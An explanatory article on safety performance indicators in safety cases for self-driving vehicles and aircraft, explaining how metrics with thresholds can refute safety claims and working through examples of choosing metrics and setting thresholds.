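# Metrics with thresholds in safety cases: how measurement can show a safety claim to be false

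## Safety cases, and what a metric with a threshold adds to them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that in Britain a new system in defence, nuclear power or rail needs one before regulators will certify it. Companies that build self-driving vehicles also write safety cases, and developers of advanced AI models have begun to.

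A safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong. Engineers write most of it before the system has seen much real use, and they can overlook things or make assumptions that later stop being true. One remedy is to find statements in the case that depend on something measurable and set a limit for each measurement, so that crossing the limit shows the statement to be false. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles, requires this and calls each measurement with its limit a safety performance indicator, or indicator for short.

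### A small safety case

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, Philip Koopman (2021), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains the parts of a safety case with an example about pedestrians. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, here that the vehicle avoids pedestrians. The argument gives the reason to believe the claim, which is that the vehicle detects people and manoeuvres to avoid them. Evidence, such as tests, analyses and simulations, supports the argument.

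"Avoids pedestrians" is too broad to test in one go, so the engineers split it into smaller claims and find evidence for each:

- The vehicle avoids pedestrians.
  - It detects pedestrians.
  - It steers around the pedestrians it has detected.
  - It stops if it cannot steer around them.

A full safety case has the same shape on a much larger scale. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tree. The root is the top claim, that the whole system is safe enough. Each claim is split into sub-claims according to a written strategy, until the claims are small enough for evidence to support them directly. Failures near the bottom of the tree are fairly common and often harmless, because other safeguards and safety margins stop them from spreading. For example, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the radar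 picks up. If the top claim fails, however, the whole case is invalid.

Ratiu and colleagues list some ways such a tree can be unsound. The evidence at the bottom may be weak, or an assumption from design time may stop holding once the environment changes. The split into sub-claims may also be incomplete. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) recounts a collision that such a split could easily leave out. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian anyway, and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the robotaxi pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath.

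The sub-claims in the small case above (detect, steer, stop) cover the moments before contact, but not what the vehicle should do after it has hit someone. A reviewer could find every piece of evidence sound and never notice this gap. The robotaxi company tried to present the event as freakish and unforeseeable, which Koopman and Widen plainly don't accept. Even if it was, a safety case has to cope with events that its writers did not foresee.

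Indicators are a way to keep checking the safety argument itself after release, which the older automotive approach does not require. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that deals with malfunctions, defines a safety case in terms of evidence from development activities. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, the industry presumes a vehicle safe once it enters series production and treats any defect found later as a fault in development or manufacturing.

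### The definition, term by term

The first edition of UL 4600 described safety performance indicators only as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. This was so loose that people could be tempted to use the name for numbers with little bearing on safety. In June 2021, Koopman and Kane offered a tighter definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. They define an indicator as a metric "supported by evidence" that is compared with a threshold to "condition a claim" in the safety case. Three years later, Ratiu and colleagues quoted this wording as the standard's own definition.

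A metric is a value computed from measurements. Koopman and Kane's examples include incidents per million kilometres, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, significant defects per thousand lines of code, and the share of the code that unit tests cover. So the measurements can come from the vehicle itself, from its maintenance or from the development of its software.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes a measure, which engineers can observe directly, from a metric, which they calculate from measures or other metrics. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of the runway. One metric counts the taxi operations at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway. Another counts the times the system should have disengaged the neural network but failed to. Subtracting the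 second from the first gives a third metric, the number of successes.

Koopman and Kane use "supported by evidence" more narrowly than usual, to mean that the metric's value comes from measurement. A failure rate that an engineer derives from theory may belong elsewhere in the safety case, but it cannot serve as the metric in an indicator. This seems right, because indicators are meant to reveal errors in the safety case. If the theory behind the safety case is mistaken, a number derived from that theory is unlikely to expose the mistake.

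Suppose that a camera misses 1% of the pedestrians in front of it. According to Koopman and Kane, whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors pick up, how the vehicle combines their data, and where it drives. The 1% has no meaning for safety until someone has worked out how good this camera must be in this vehicle, and the threshold records that requirement. The threshold need not be a single number. It might be the boundary of a complicated region of safe states, with the metric showing whether the vehicle is inside or outside it. The comparison must still come out as true or false, or as one of several values if the safety case uses a logic with more than two. When it comes out false, the indicator is in violation.

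Denney and Pai add an explicit exposure, which is the amount of operation over which events are counted. One of their indicators allows an aircraft to run off the side of the runway (a lateral runway overrun) no more than once in a million taxi operations. Without the number of operations, the limit of one would be meaningless. Koopman and Kane get the same effect by building the exposure into the metric, as in incidents per million kilometres.

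The last part of the definition, conditioning a claim, means that every indicator is attached to a particular claim in the tree. The indicator supports the claim while the comparison is true, and if the comparison becomes false, the claim has been shown to be false. The support is weaker than the refutation because, as Ratiu and colleagues note, a claim can be false while its indicator stays true. An indicator may also stay true for years and then become false.

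In the pedestrian example, the rate at which the sensors miss people would test the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians. The rate at which the vehicle enters a buffer zone around a person could test the claim that it steers around them. Koopman's 2021 talk lists both rates as examples of indicators, but each would still need a threshold.

According to Koopman and Kane, the purpose of an indicator is to reveal when a safety case has missed a reason why a claim could be false, or relied on an assumption that holds less well on the road than expected. An indicator can do this without anyone having listed the possible causes in advance. A count of collisions with pedestrians would include the robotaxi's collision even if no engineer had imagined a person being thrown into the vehicle's path. Someone would still have to investigate the collision to discover that the safety case had no claim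 about the vehicle moving off afterwards.

### What the definition excludes

A metric is not an indicator if it has no threshold or if no safety claim depends on it. Koopman and Kane call such a metric a key performance indicator, the business term for a number that managers watch. "Performance measure" is less confusing.

Their example is how smoothly a vehicle takes corners. Passengers care about this, so a developer has good reason to track it, but it may have little or nothing to do with how often the vehicle crashes. They concede that the two could be related, since sloppy control may go along with crashes. Under the definition, a developer who believes that rough cornering is a sign of dangerous control should add two things to the safety case: a claim about control that rough cornering would contradict, and a limit on roughness. Smoothness then becomes an indicator. Without the claim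 and the limit, it measures only comfort, even if it is presented as safety evidence.

Koopman and Kane state that under UL 4600, anything not in the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety. This is a useful rule for people writing a safety case, because it obliges them to include everything relevant. But the definition does not hold in practice if the case has gaps, and a hazard that no claim covers, not even a top-level one, will have no indicator either.

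An indicator also differs from a safety monitor, the device or software that watches a single vehicle as it drives and slows it or shuts it down when something goes wrong. Some indicator violations will also trigger a shutdown, but many call for nothing that an individual vehicle could do, and some become visible only in retrospect, in data from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a developer whose safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If a vehicle has such an incident, the developer has to check the fleet's history, because nothing on board the vehicle can show whether this is the one incident allowed or one of too many.

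Denney and Pai make a similar distinction by timescale. Runtime risk assessment happens during a mission, such as one trip along the taxiway. Revising the estimate of operational risk happens between missions and over the life of the system, perhaps with data from many aircraft. A monitor protects the people near one vehicle today, whereas an indicator is used to check whether the reasons for letting the fleet operate still hold.

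### From aviation to UL 4600

The term "safety performance indicator" comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international rules for flying, says it has had provisions on safety management in force since as early as November 2001. In 2013 it gathered the main provisions from six annexes to its founding convention into a single one, Annex 19. That annex defined a safety performance indicator as a "data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance" (quoted in Beatty, 2018, *Indicating Safety Performance*). The level that an airline or a government planned to reach had a separate name, the safety performance target.

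ICAO has since changed the wording. An amendment that became applicable on 26 November 2026 calls the indicator a "metric" and adds that it may track progress towards a safety objective, according to the slides of ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026). The target remains a separate term, so a safety performance indicator in aviation is still the number alone, while in UL 4600 it is the number and its limit. Readers who move between the two fields can easily confuse these meanings.

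Koopman and Kane call their definition a superset of the aviation usage because it includes technical metrics and design-stage metrics as well as operational ones. It does cover more subject matter, but it is stricter in form. An airline could track a parameter with no target and no safety case behind it, and ICAO's definition would cover that parameter, but Koopman and Kane's would not.

The link between measurement and the argument came from research on safety cases. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed safety cases that engineers would keep current throughout a system's life, and gave an example from aviation. Denney and Pai later described it as the first paper to suggest connecting safety monitoring to changes in the assurance argument. In 2020, UL 4600 made a similar idea a requirement for self-driving vehicles.

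Denney and Pai argue that an indicator attached only to a claim can show which part of the argument may have failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. The complaint is reasonable because a false claim near the bottom of the tree could raise the risk a lot or hardly at all, and its place in the argument doesn't always show which. Their method therefore also connects indicators to a model of how accidents develop, so that a bad reading feeds into a new estimate of risk.

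### What UL 4600 requires, and what it leaves to the developer

The third edition of the standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, came out in March 2023 and added autonomous trucking to the scope. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists it as the most recent edition. The standard calls the thing under assessment an "item" because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes as well as on the vehicle. A metric about repairs can therefore belong in a vehicle's safety case.

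Ratiu and colleagues explain that chapters 5 to 17 of the document set out, in numbered clauses, what a safety case must contain. Each clause has "prompt elements", detailed points that the case should address. These range from mandatory to recommended, and some warn of pitfalls. Chapter 16, on metrics and indicators, requires developers to build indicators into the safety case. It also covers how to define them, how to collect data on violations, and how to use that data to improve the item. A further clause covers using other data to make the indicators more predictive.

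Indicators appear in other chapters as well. For instance, when developers analyze how a planned software update will affect safety, they must consider whether the indicators need updating too. Engineers must also record which configuration each set of indicator data came from. Otherwise, someone could mistake a good result from an older version of the software for evidence about the current one.

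UL states that the standard defines no pass or fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable levels of risk. The standard even leaves the meaning of "safe" to the developer. As Koopman and Widen summarise the definitions, an item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", and whoever creates the case must say what that means and argue that the item achieves it. Two companies could therefore follow the standard faithfully and choose quite different thresholds for the same metric.

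Independent assessment provides a check on this, though not a very strong one. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an independent assessor must examine the safety case, but the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. The assessor reports how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the safety case contains, and the developer need not show the case to anyone outside. The public may therefore learn that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without learning any of the thresholds used in its safety case.

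## Choosing a metric that can prove a claim false

UL 4600 and related literature give many examples of indicators but, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, often leave the reasoning behind them implicit. A developer needs that reasoning to choose what to measure, because a self-driving vehicle produces far more numbers than anyone could review, and many of them would look the same whether a given claim was true or false.

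### When a metric crosses its threshold

Suppose a safety case claims that a vehicle's sensors detect pedestrians well enough, and the developer counts missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles. Leaving chance aside, the inference goes like this:

1. If the claim is true, the data are sound, the threshold is right and the vehicle is driving in the conditions that the safety case expects, then the count will stay within the threshold.
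2. The count has gone over the threshold.
3. Therefore the claim is false, or the data are unsound, or the threshold is wrong, or the conditions are not the expected ones.

This form of inference, called modus tollens, is valid, but it shows only that something in the first line is false, not which part. Scientists have the same difficulty when an experiment contradicts a theory, because the instrument may be faulty.

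Engineers disagree about how to describe a claim whose indicator is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* says the claim "has been falsified". *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, a 2024 slide deck from Edge Case Research, calls it only "potentially invalid", a weaker wording that the logic supports.

An example in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) shows why. An alarm goes off when a fleet's rate of missed pedestrians exceeds the rate in the test results by 10%. The test and design evidence may then be at fault. But the vehicles may also be driving in an environment the developers did not anticipate, the developers may have set the limit wrongly, or the misses may come from one isolated episode in unusual conditions.

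The vehicle in this example comfortably beat the safety requirement in testing, so it could miss 10% more pedestrians on the road and still meet the requirement. Crossing the limit would refute the claim that the vehicle performs as well on the road as it did in the tests, but the claim that it meets the requirement might still be true. A developer has to check which claim the threshold applies to before announcing that a claim is false.

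"Has been falsified" is more accurate when the claim itself states the limit, for instance that the sensors miss no more than two pedestrians per 1,000 miles on certain roads. The threshold can't be wrong, because it is part of the claim. If the measured rate is above two, and someone has checked that the data are sound and come from those roads, the claim is false.

Labelling data "potentially invalid" is risky because blaming the data is so convenient. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) describes an Airbus A300 flight in 1997 on which the indicated roll rate went above 40 degrees per second. The design treated such a high rate as implausible, and the resulting reset left the pilots without any instruments. But the reading was correct, and the pilots were trying to recover the aircraft from a major upset.

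*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses the term defeater for a reason to doubt part of a safety case, and compares its role to that of falsification in science. A claim counts as unsupported as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it, and an investigation then either confirms or refutes the defeater. The same rule would suit indicators. A claim would lose its support as soon as its indicator went into violation, but it would count as false only after someone had ruled out bad data, a wrong threshold and unexpected conditions.

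### When a metric stays within its threshold

A claim can still be false while its indicator stays true. Missed pedestrians are an example, since it is not obvious how a vehicle could count people it failed to detect. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) suggests using three different types of sensor, accepting the majority result, and recording how often one sensor disagrees with the other two. This works when a single sensor misses someone. If two sensors miss the same person, the majority is wrong, and the metric records the correct sensor as the one in error. If all three miss the person, there is no disagreement to record, so the metric can stay low while the vehicle fails in the most dangerous way.

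How much a good reading supports a claim depends on how likely a bad one would have been if the claim were false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives several measures of this, of which the simplest is the difference P(C|E) − P(C). Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, and P(C|E) is its probability afterwards. Suppose an engineer starts out 90% confident in a claim, and the metric is certain to stay within its threshold if the claim is true. Bayes' rule then gives these results for a good reading:

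| Chance of a good reading if the claim is false | Confidence after a good reading | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 9.4 |
| 50% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 90.1% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 0 |

The figures are made up, and many practitioners distrust this kind of arithmetic. In interviews cited by the same paper, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. But the pattern in the table does not depend on the exact numbers. A metric that is certain to give a good reading whether the claim is true or false can neither refute the claim nor support it. So before adopting a metric, it helps to ask what it would read if the claim were false.

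### What a false claim does to the claims above it

Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules for a positive argument, a claim that rests on sub-claims counts as true only if all of them are true, along with any side-claim that justifies the step from them to the claim. Otherwise the claim is "unsupported" rather than false, because a claim can be true even when the reason given for it is bad.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contains a hypothetical safety case that includes the claim that the developers of an AI model would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims cover the stages of this process, and a side-claim states that the stages follow each other without delay. Suppose the stages are allowed three days, three days and one day. If the middle stage takes four days, its sub-claim is false. But if the first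 and last stages take one day each, the total is six days, which is still within the seven-day limit, though the developers can no longer use their original argument for the seven-day claim.

A false subclaim sometimes makes the claim it supports false. If the claim is only that every vehicle in the fleet has passed its brake inspection, one failed inspection makes it false. Most claims in a safety case are not like this, because safety margins can keep the whole system safe even when one part falls short.

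Koopman gives the example of a vehicle that must never pass a cyclist at less than one metre, and whose designers have programmed it to leave two metres. If it consistently leaves 1.5 metres, the claim about the design is false, though the claim about safety is still true. The vehicle has a fault that might matter on another occasion. A developer who measured only violations of the one-metre limit would not discover the fault until the vehicle passed a cyclist too closely. A pass at 0.99 metres breaks a hard safety limit, so it makes no sense to call it 1% worse than a pass at one metre.

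Backup systems can hide much larger errors. A vehicle with two redundant computers might drive all day without trouble while one of them crashed every ten minutes. If the safety case assumed that each computer would crash once a year, that one would be crashing about 50,000 times as often as assumed. If the other computer is as reliable as expected and fails independently, both would also be down at once about 50,000 times as often as expected. Counting only the times both were down would probably show nothing for some time, whereas counting crashes on each computer would reveal the problem on the first day.

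Low-level indicators are worth having even though their violations rarely mean the vehicle is unsafe, because the safety margin that protects passengers when a sub-claim is false also keeps the false sub-claim from showing up in top-level metrics.

### Finding metrics in the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy say that developers often monitor whatever data happen to be available, or rely on engineering judgement alone. They propose asking, for each element of the safety case, what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat it. For each such challenge, the engineers work out what evidence would show that it had occurred, what they must monitor to get that evidence, and what reading should set off an alarm.

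Their example is the part of a safety case that deals with detecting objects. Some of the results are:

| Statement in the safety case | What to monitor | What sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection meets its safety requirement | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | A rate per 1,000 miles more than 10% above that in the test results |
| The tests cover the conditions in which the vehicle drives | Light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
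| The test vehicle represents the vehicles on the road | Changes to sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
| The developers built the detection software soundly | The software version in use | A version that nobody has approved |

Only the missed pedestrians directly show how well the vehicle detects people. If a garage fits a different camera, the old test results are still accurate but no longer describe this vehicle. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between evidence and claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, and an undermining defeater gives reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. Engineers who look for all three kinds find metrics they would miss if they only asked how well the vehicle was performing.

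A much larger trial comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*, wrote a safety argument of about 500 nodes for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. They searched its claims and defeaters for things that could be measured and found 19 performance indicators. One claim was that the control room would hear of any failed beam detector, and its indicator requires fewer than one unreported critical failure per run. Unreported failures are the right thing to count, because a single one would refute the claim. They don't appear in the control room's reports, so somebody has to look for them in another way.

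CERN's experts agreed that the indicators were reasonable and said the laboratory's existing system for analysing incidents already covered most of them. Rees and colleagues take this as confirmation of the method. It shows that the method produces sensible metrics, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds metrics experienced engineers would have missed.

How good the metric is depends heavily on how precisely the engineers describe the defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to derive a measurement from. They propose a standard card for each defeater, with fields for the event that triggers it, the conditions in which it applies and how to monitor it.

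One of the cards concerns a drone that must detect and avoid other aircraft, using radar, optical sensors and radio signals from those aircraft. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone then switches back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card records that in two of eight test flights this delayed evasive action past the required limit. That requirement supplies a metric, the time from detection to evasive action, and a threshold of two seconds. According to the card, the drone's confidence in its own detections is a poor alternative metric because it becomes unreliable when the sensors are badly calibrated.

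Metrics can also come from barriers, which are safeguards that stop a cause from becoming a hazard, or a hazard from becoming harm. One example is the mechanism that disengages the neural network on the self-taxiing aircraft. Koopman recommends measuring how often the vehicle relies on such safeguards and how often they work. If a safety case assumes that a safeguard works 99% of the time but it works only 90% of the time, ten times as many failures get past it than the case assumes.

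Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, derives monitors from the logic of the argument. He writes a step in a safety case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

In the safety argument, the claim C follows if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold for a system S. A program searches for situations in which the assumptions hold but the claim fails. Each such situation reveals an assumption that the engineers forgot to write down, which they can consider monitoring in operation.

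Rushby tries this on a pair of computers that calculate the same commands for an aircraft's controls. A checker compares their outputs and raises a fault flag if they differ. The claim is that the commands are correct unless the flag is up. It turns out to need three assumptions:

- When both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- When the computers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
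- When the computers receive the same input, it is the correct input.

Counting how often the flag goes up could never reveal a breach of the assumption about faulty computers, because two computers that make the same mistake agree with each other. Rushby notes that comparing the inputs as well as the outputs would deal with the case of different inputs. The search is exhaustive only within the model, so engineers have to think of causes outside it themselves, such as electrical noise from a shared power supply, which could make both computers fail in the same way.

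### Leading and lagging indicators

All these methods depend on somebody foreseeing how a claim might fail, or on a model that includes the failure. Counting harm does not. The number of collisions, injuries and deaths is a lagging indicator, one that registers harm or incidents after they occur. A leading indicator is meant to give warning beforehand. For a self-driving vehicle it might be:

- the rate at which one sensor misses pedestrians
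- the share of the time that the vehicle follows another too closely to stop if it braked hard
- the number of near misses
- how often the vehicle unexpectedly resorts to a fail-safe.

The boundary between leading and lagging metrics is not entirely settled. Rees and colleagues class breaches of operating rules as lagging, while Koopman treats traffic violations as partly leading, because a vehicle that keeps breaking the rules will probably crash eventually. Both views make sense because the label depends on which harm the developer wants to predict. A near miss, for example, comes after the failure that caused it and before the crash it may foreshadow.

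According to Ratiu and colleagues, a note in UL 4600 states that relying solely on lagging indicators is not acceptable. The obvious reason is that these indicators reveal a problem only after someone gets hurt. They also can't help a developer decide whether to put the vehicles on the road, because the figures don't exist yet. Serious crashes are also rare enough that a small fleet could be quite dangerous and still have a clean record.

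Leading indicators avoid these problems only if they predict harm, which is much less certain than their name suggests. For human drivers, the ratio of minor to severe crashes is known, so a count of minor crashes gives a rough estimate of severe ones. Koopman doubts that the same ratio holds for self-driving cars. A computer might avoid scraped bumpers very well and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road. He insists that developers argue how each leading metric relates to harm, and warns against choosing metrics because they are easy to collect.

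The link between proxy measures and safety outcomes is also uncertain in aviation, which has far more operating experience than self-driving vehicles. *How does aviation industry measure safety performance?* found that the industry recognised the need to measure safety activities as well as accidents, but had not made this part of its assessments, partly because it lacked empirical evidence about how such proxies relate to outcomes.

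This doubt affects some uses of a leading indicator more than others. If a camera misses more pedestrians than the safety case allows, that counts against the claim about the camera even if no crash follows. But a developer who argues that there will be few crashes because the camera's figures are good assumes that those figures predict crashes, and should state that assumption in the safety case as a separate claim. The developer can then test that claim against the lagging indicators, a comparison that UL 4600 highly recommends.

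### One claim and two candidate metrics

Suppose a safety case claims that a vehicle fails to detect no more than two pedestrians per 1,000 miles on city streets in daylight, and the developer is considering two metrics to test this claim.

One possible metric is the average confidence score that the vehicle's software gives to the pedestrians it detects, with a threshold of 95%. This is easy to collect because the software already produces the scores, but it cannot show the claim to be false, since the claim implies nothing about what the average should be. A pedestrian whom the software misses has no score, so the vehicle could fail to detect half the people on the street and still average 98% on the rest. The average could also fall to 90% while the software detects everybody with slightly less certainty.

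Confidence scores may still be useful for testing other claims. Koopman suggests tracking how often a vehicle classifies objects with low confidence, as a sign that it is encountering things unlike its training data. A developer could attach that metric to a claim that the training data represent the streets where the vehicle drives.

Alternatively, people could review a random sample of the vehicle's recordings, mark every pedestrian they can find, and compare their marks with what the software detected at the time. The metric is the number of pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles, and the threshold is two. Again leaving chance aside, the count should not exceed two if the claim is true, the reviewers are accurate, the sample is representative and the vehicle was on city streets in daylight. A count of five would mean that the claim or one of those assumptions was false, and the developer could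 check each assumption in turn, perhaps starting with a second team of reviewers.

This costs much more, but it counts people the software missed completely, as long as they appear in the recordings. A pedestrian whom none of the sensors picked up would still not be counted. The developer would have to learn about that person from a complaint, a witness or a collision.

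## Setting the threshold from the context

A well-chosen metric still needs a threshold, and setting one mostly means finding out how the system will be used. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* left open whether a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is good enough. Some invented numbers show how much the answer can vary.

### One camera, many thresholds

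The developer first has to decide what counts as a miss. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames and one that can't see something a mile away, and concludes that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident. The first sensor misses the object in 1.7% of frames, but never for more than an instant. In what follows, a miss means that a sensor fails to detect a person in the vehicle's path in time for the vehicle to stop.

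Suppose the vehicle is allowed to miss a person in its path at most once per million kilometres. In a city centre, someone is in its path every 100 km, or 10,000 people per million kilometres. On a motorway, someone is in its path every 100,000 km, or ten people per million kilometres. The vehicle may also have a second sensor that misses 1% of people, and it brakes if either sensor detects someone.

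If the two sensors fail independently, they both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases. If their failures tend to coincide, the figure is higher. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for two detectors that each have a small miss rate p:

p(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The results are:

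| Sensors | People missed | Misses per million km, city centre | Misses per million km, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Two sensors, independent failures | 0.01% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 | 0.011 |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.6 | 0.61% | 61 | 0.061 |

The camera misses 1% in every row. That is a hundred times the limit for the city centre, but only a tenth of the limit for the motorway. Adding an independent second sensor just meets the city-centre limit, but if the two sensors' misses have a correlation of only 0.1, the pair's miss rate is 11 times that limit.

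The same arithmetic run backwards gives the threshold. A camera working alone on the motorway could miss up to 10% of people. In the city, each of two independent sensors could miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.1 the limit for each sensor falls to about 0.1%, and with a correlation of 0.6 it falls to about 0.017%. So the threshold for the same metric varies by a factor of 600, with no change in how often the vehicle may miss someone. (The motorway figure is too lax in one respect. A person hit at motorway speed is much more likely to die, so a developer should probably allow fewer misses there.)

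The correlation is the hardest of these numbers to find. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation between their errors was above 0.7. When they were trained on separate sets, it was still about 0.58 for handwritten letters and 0.65 for photographs. These were toy tasks in which both networks classified the same image, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results do not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

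Different sensors can still fail for the same reason. According to the fault catalogue *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fog reduces contrast in camera images and shortens the range of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar works well in poor visibility, but in highly reflective surroundings it can detect objects that aren't there. The best sensor to pair with a camera therefore depends on the weather and the place, and a correlation between failures measured on clear days may be much too low for a foggy city.

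The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on aircraft systems from the American aviation regulator, treats failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. This rule is sensible for cars too, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation between failures to be low enough would take about as much test data as testing the complete system directly.

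### Working back from the accident

The limit of one miss per million kilometres was assumed. Denney and Pai instead start from the accident to be avoided and work back to the parts of the system that should prevent it. Their example is the self-taxiing aircraft in one operating context: 25 knots, dusk, poor visibility, a wet runway and no crosswind.

The accident is an overrun at the side of the runway, and the hazard that leads to it is straying further from the centreline than the design allows. Two of the possible causes are a controller that steers the wrong way and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. Barriers stand at several points in the chain:

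cause → preventive barriers → aircraft too far from the centreline → emergency braking → runway overrun

The preventive barriers are perception failover (the paper's term for the mechanism that disengages the neural network), runtime monitoring, a backup controller and redundancy.

The target level of safety applies at the accident end of the chain. It is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm per unit of exposure, which in the example is one overrun per million taxi operations. Engineers then divide this target among the causes and barriers.

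Denney and Pai suppose that the markings are invisible in 5% of operations and that perception failover works 75% of the time. The markings would then be invisible and the failover would fail in 5% × 25% = 1.25% of operations. To keep overruns from this cause to one in a million, the remaining barriers together could fail at most once in 12,500 of those operations, and even that would leave no room for overruns from other causes. If the failover worked 95% of the time, the remaining barriers could fail once in 2,500. A barrier's threshold depends on the other barriers, just as the camera's depended on the second sensor. This calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently.

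Denney and Pai estimate about 16 overruns per million operations for the whole chain in this context. They put that in a low-risk category and assume that the category meets the target of one in a million, but their estimate is well above that target. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how a broad category can hide a large gap between an estimate and a target.

The indicator for this target counts overruns over an exposure, with a limit of one overrun in a million taxi operations. The exposure could also be measured in hours. If an average taxi operation took six minutes, the same limit would be one overrun in 100,000 hours. An aircraft whose true overrun rate exactly met the target would still sometimes exceed the limit by chance.

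### Dividing the budget as well as the exposure

Denney and Pai next derive a limit for a single operating context. If 10% of all taxi operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, they reduce the exposure to 100,000 operations and leave the limit at one overrun.

This goes wrong when the limits for the other contexts are set the same way. Suppose there are ten contexts, each with 10% of the operations and a limit of one overrun in 100,000. In a million operations, each context could have one overrun without any indicator going into violation, for a total of ten overruns, ten times the target.

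The mistake is to divide the exposure without dividing the budget. If each context has a share w of the operations and an overrun rate r, the target requires that

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ ≤ 1/1,000,000

If a context makes up 10% of operations, a rate of one in 100,000 in that context uses up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the other 90%. Denney and Pai write that the target must first be allocated to the context, but their example skips that step.

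The simplest correct division gives every context the same rate, one overrun in a million operations. For the wet runway at dusk, this means a tenth of an overrun per 100,000 operations. Overruns can only be counted in whole numbers, so the exposure has to go back up to a million operations in that context, which the fleet would reach only after ten million operations in all. Alternatively, the engineers could decide that dusk on a wet runway is unavoidably dangerous and give it half the budget. Its limit would then be one overrun in 200,000 operations, and the limit for everything else would be one in 1.8 million.

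The undivided limit still has some use, because two overruns in those 100,000 operations would also break the limit for the whole million. But the general indicator would have detected the violation anyway, and meeting the undivided limit in each of ten contexts would not show that the target had been met.

Aviation has an older example in which the division does add up. The FAA recounts that in the 1960s, when British authorities were working on the Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That left one per ten million hours for systems. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authorities assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share:

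1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The result depends on the assumptions being right. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just within its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA still uses one in a billion, but it says its numbers are not accident-rate goals and meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Meeting the limit also does not make a design acceptable if a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is.

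### A threshold taken from test results

For perception failover, Denney and Pai choose the threshold in a different way. They suppose that the barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests and failed in eight. They represent this with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is in the light of the tests:

- Mean: 24/32 = 0.75
- Standard deviation: √(24 × 8 / (32² × 33)) ≈ 0.075

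To be conservative, they look for a success rate of 0.825 or more, which is at least one standard deviation above the mean. They conclude that the barrier should succeed in at least eight of ten taxi operations, so the threshold is two failures in ten.

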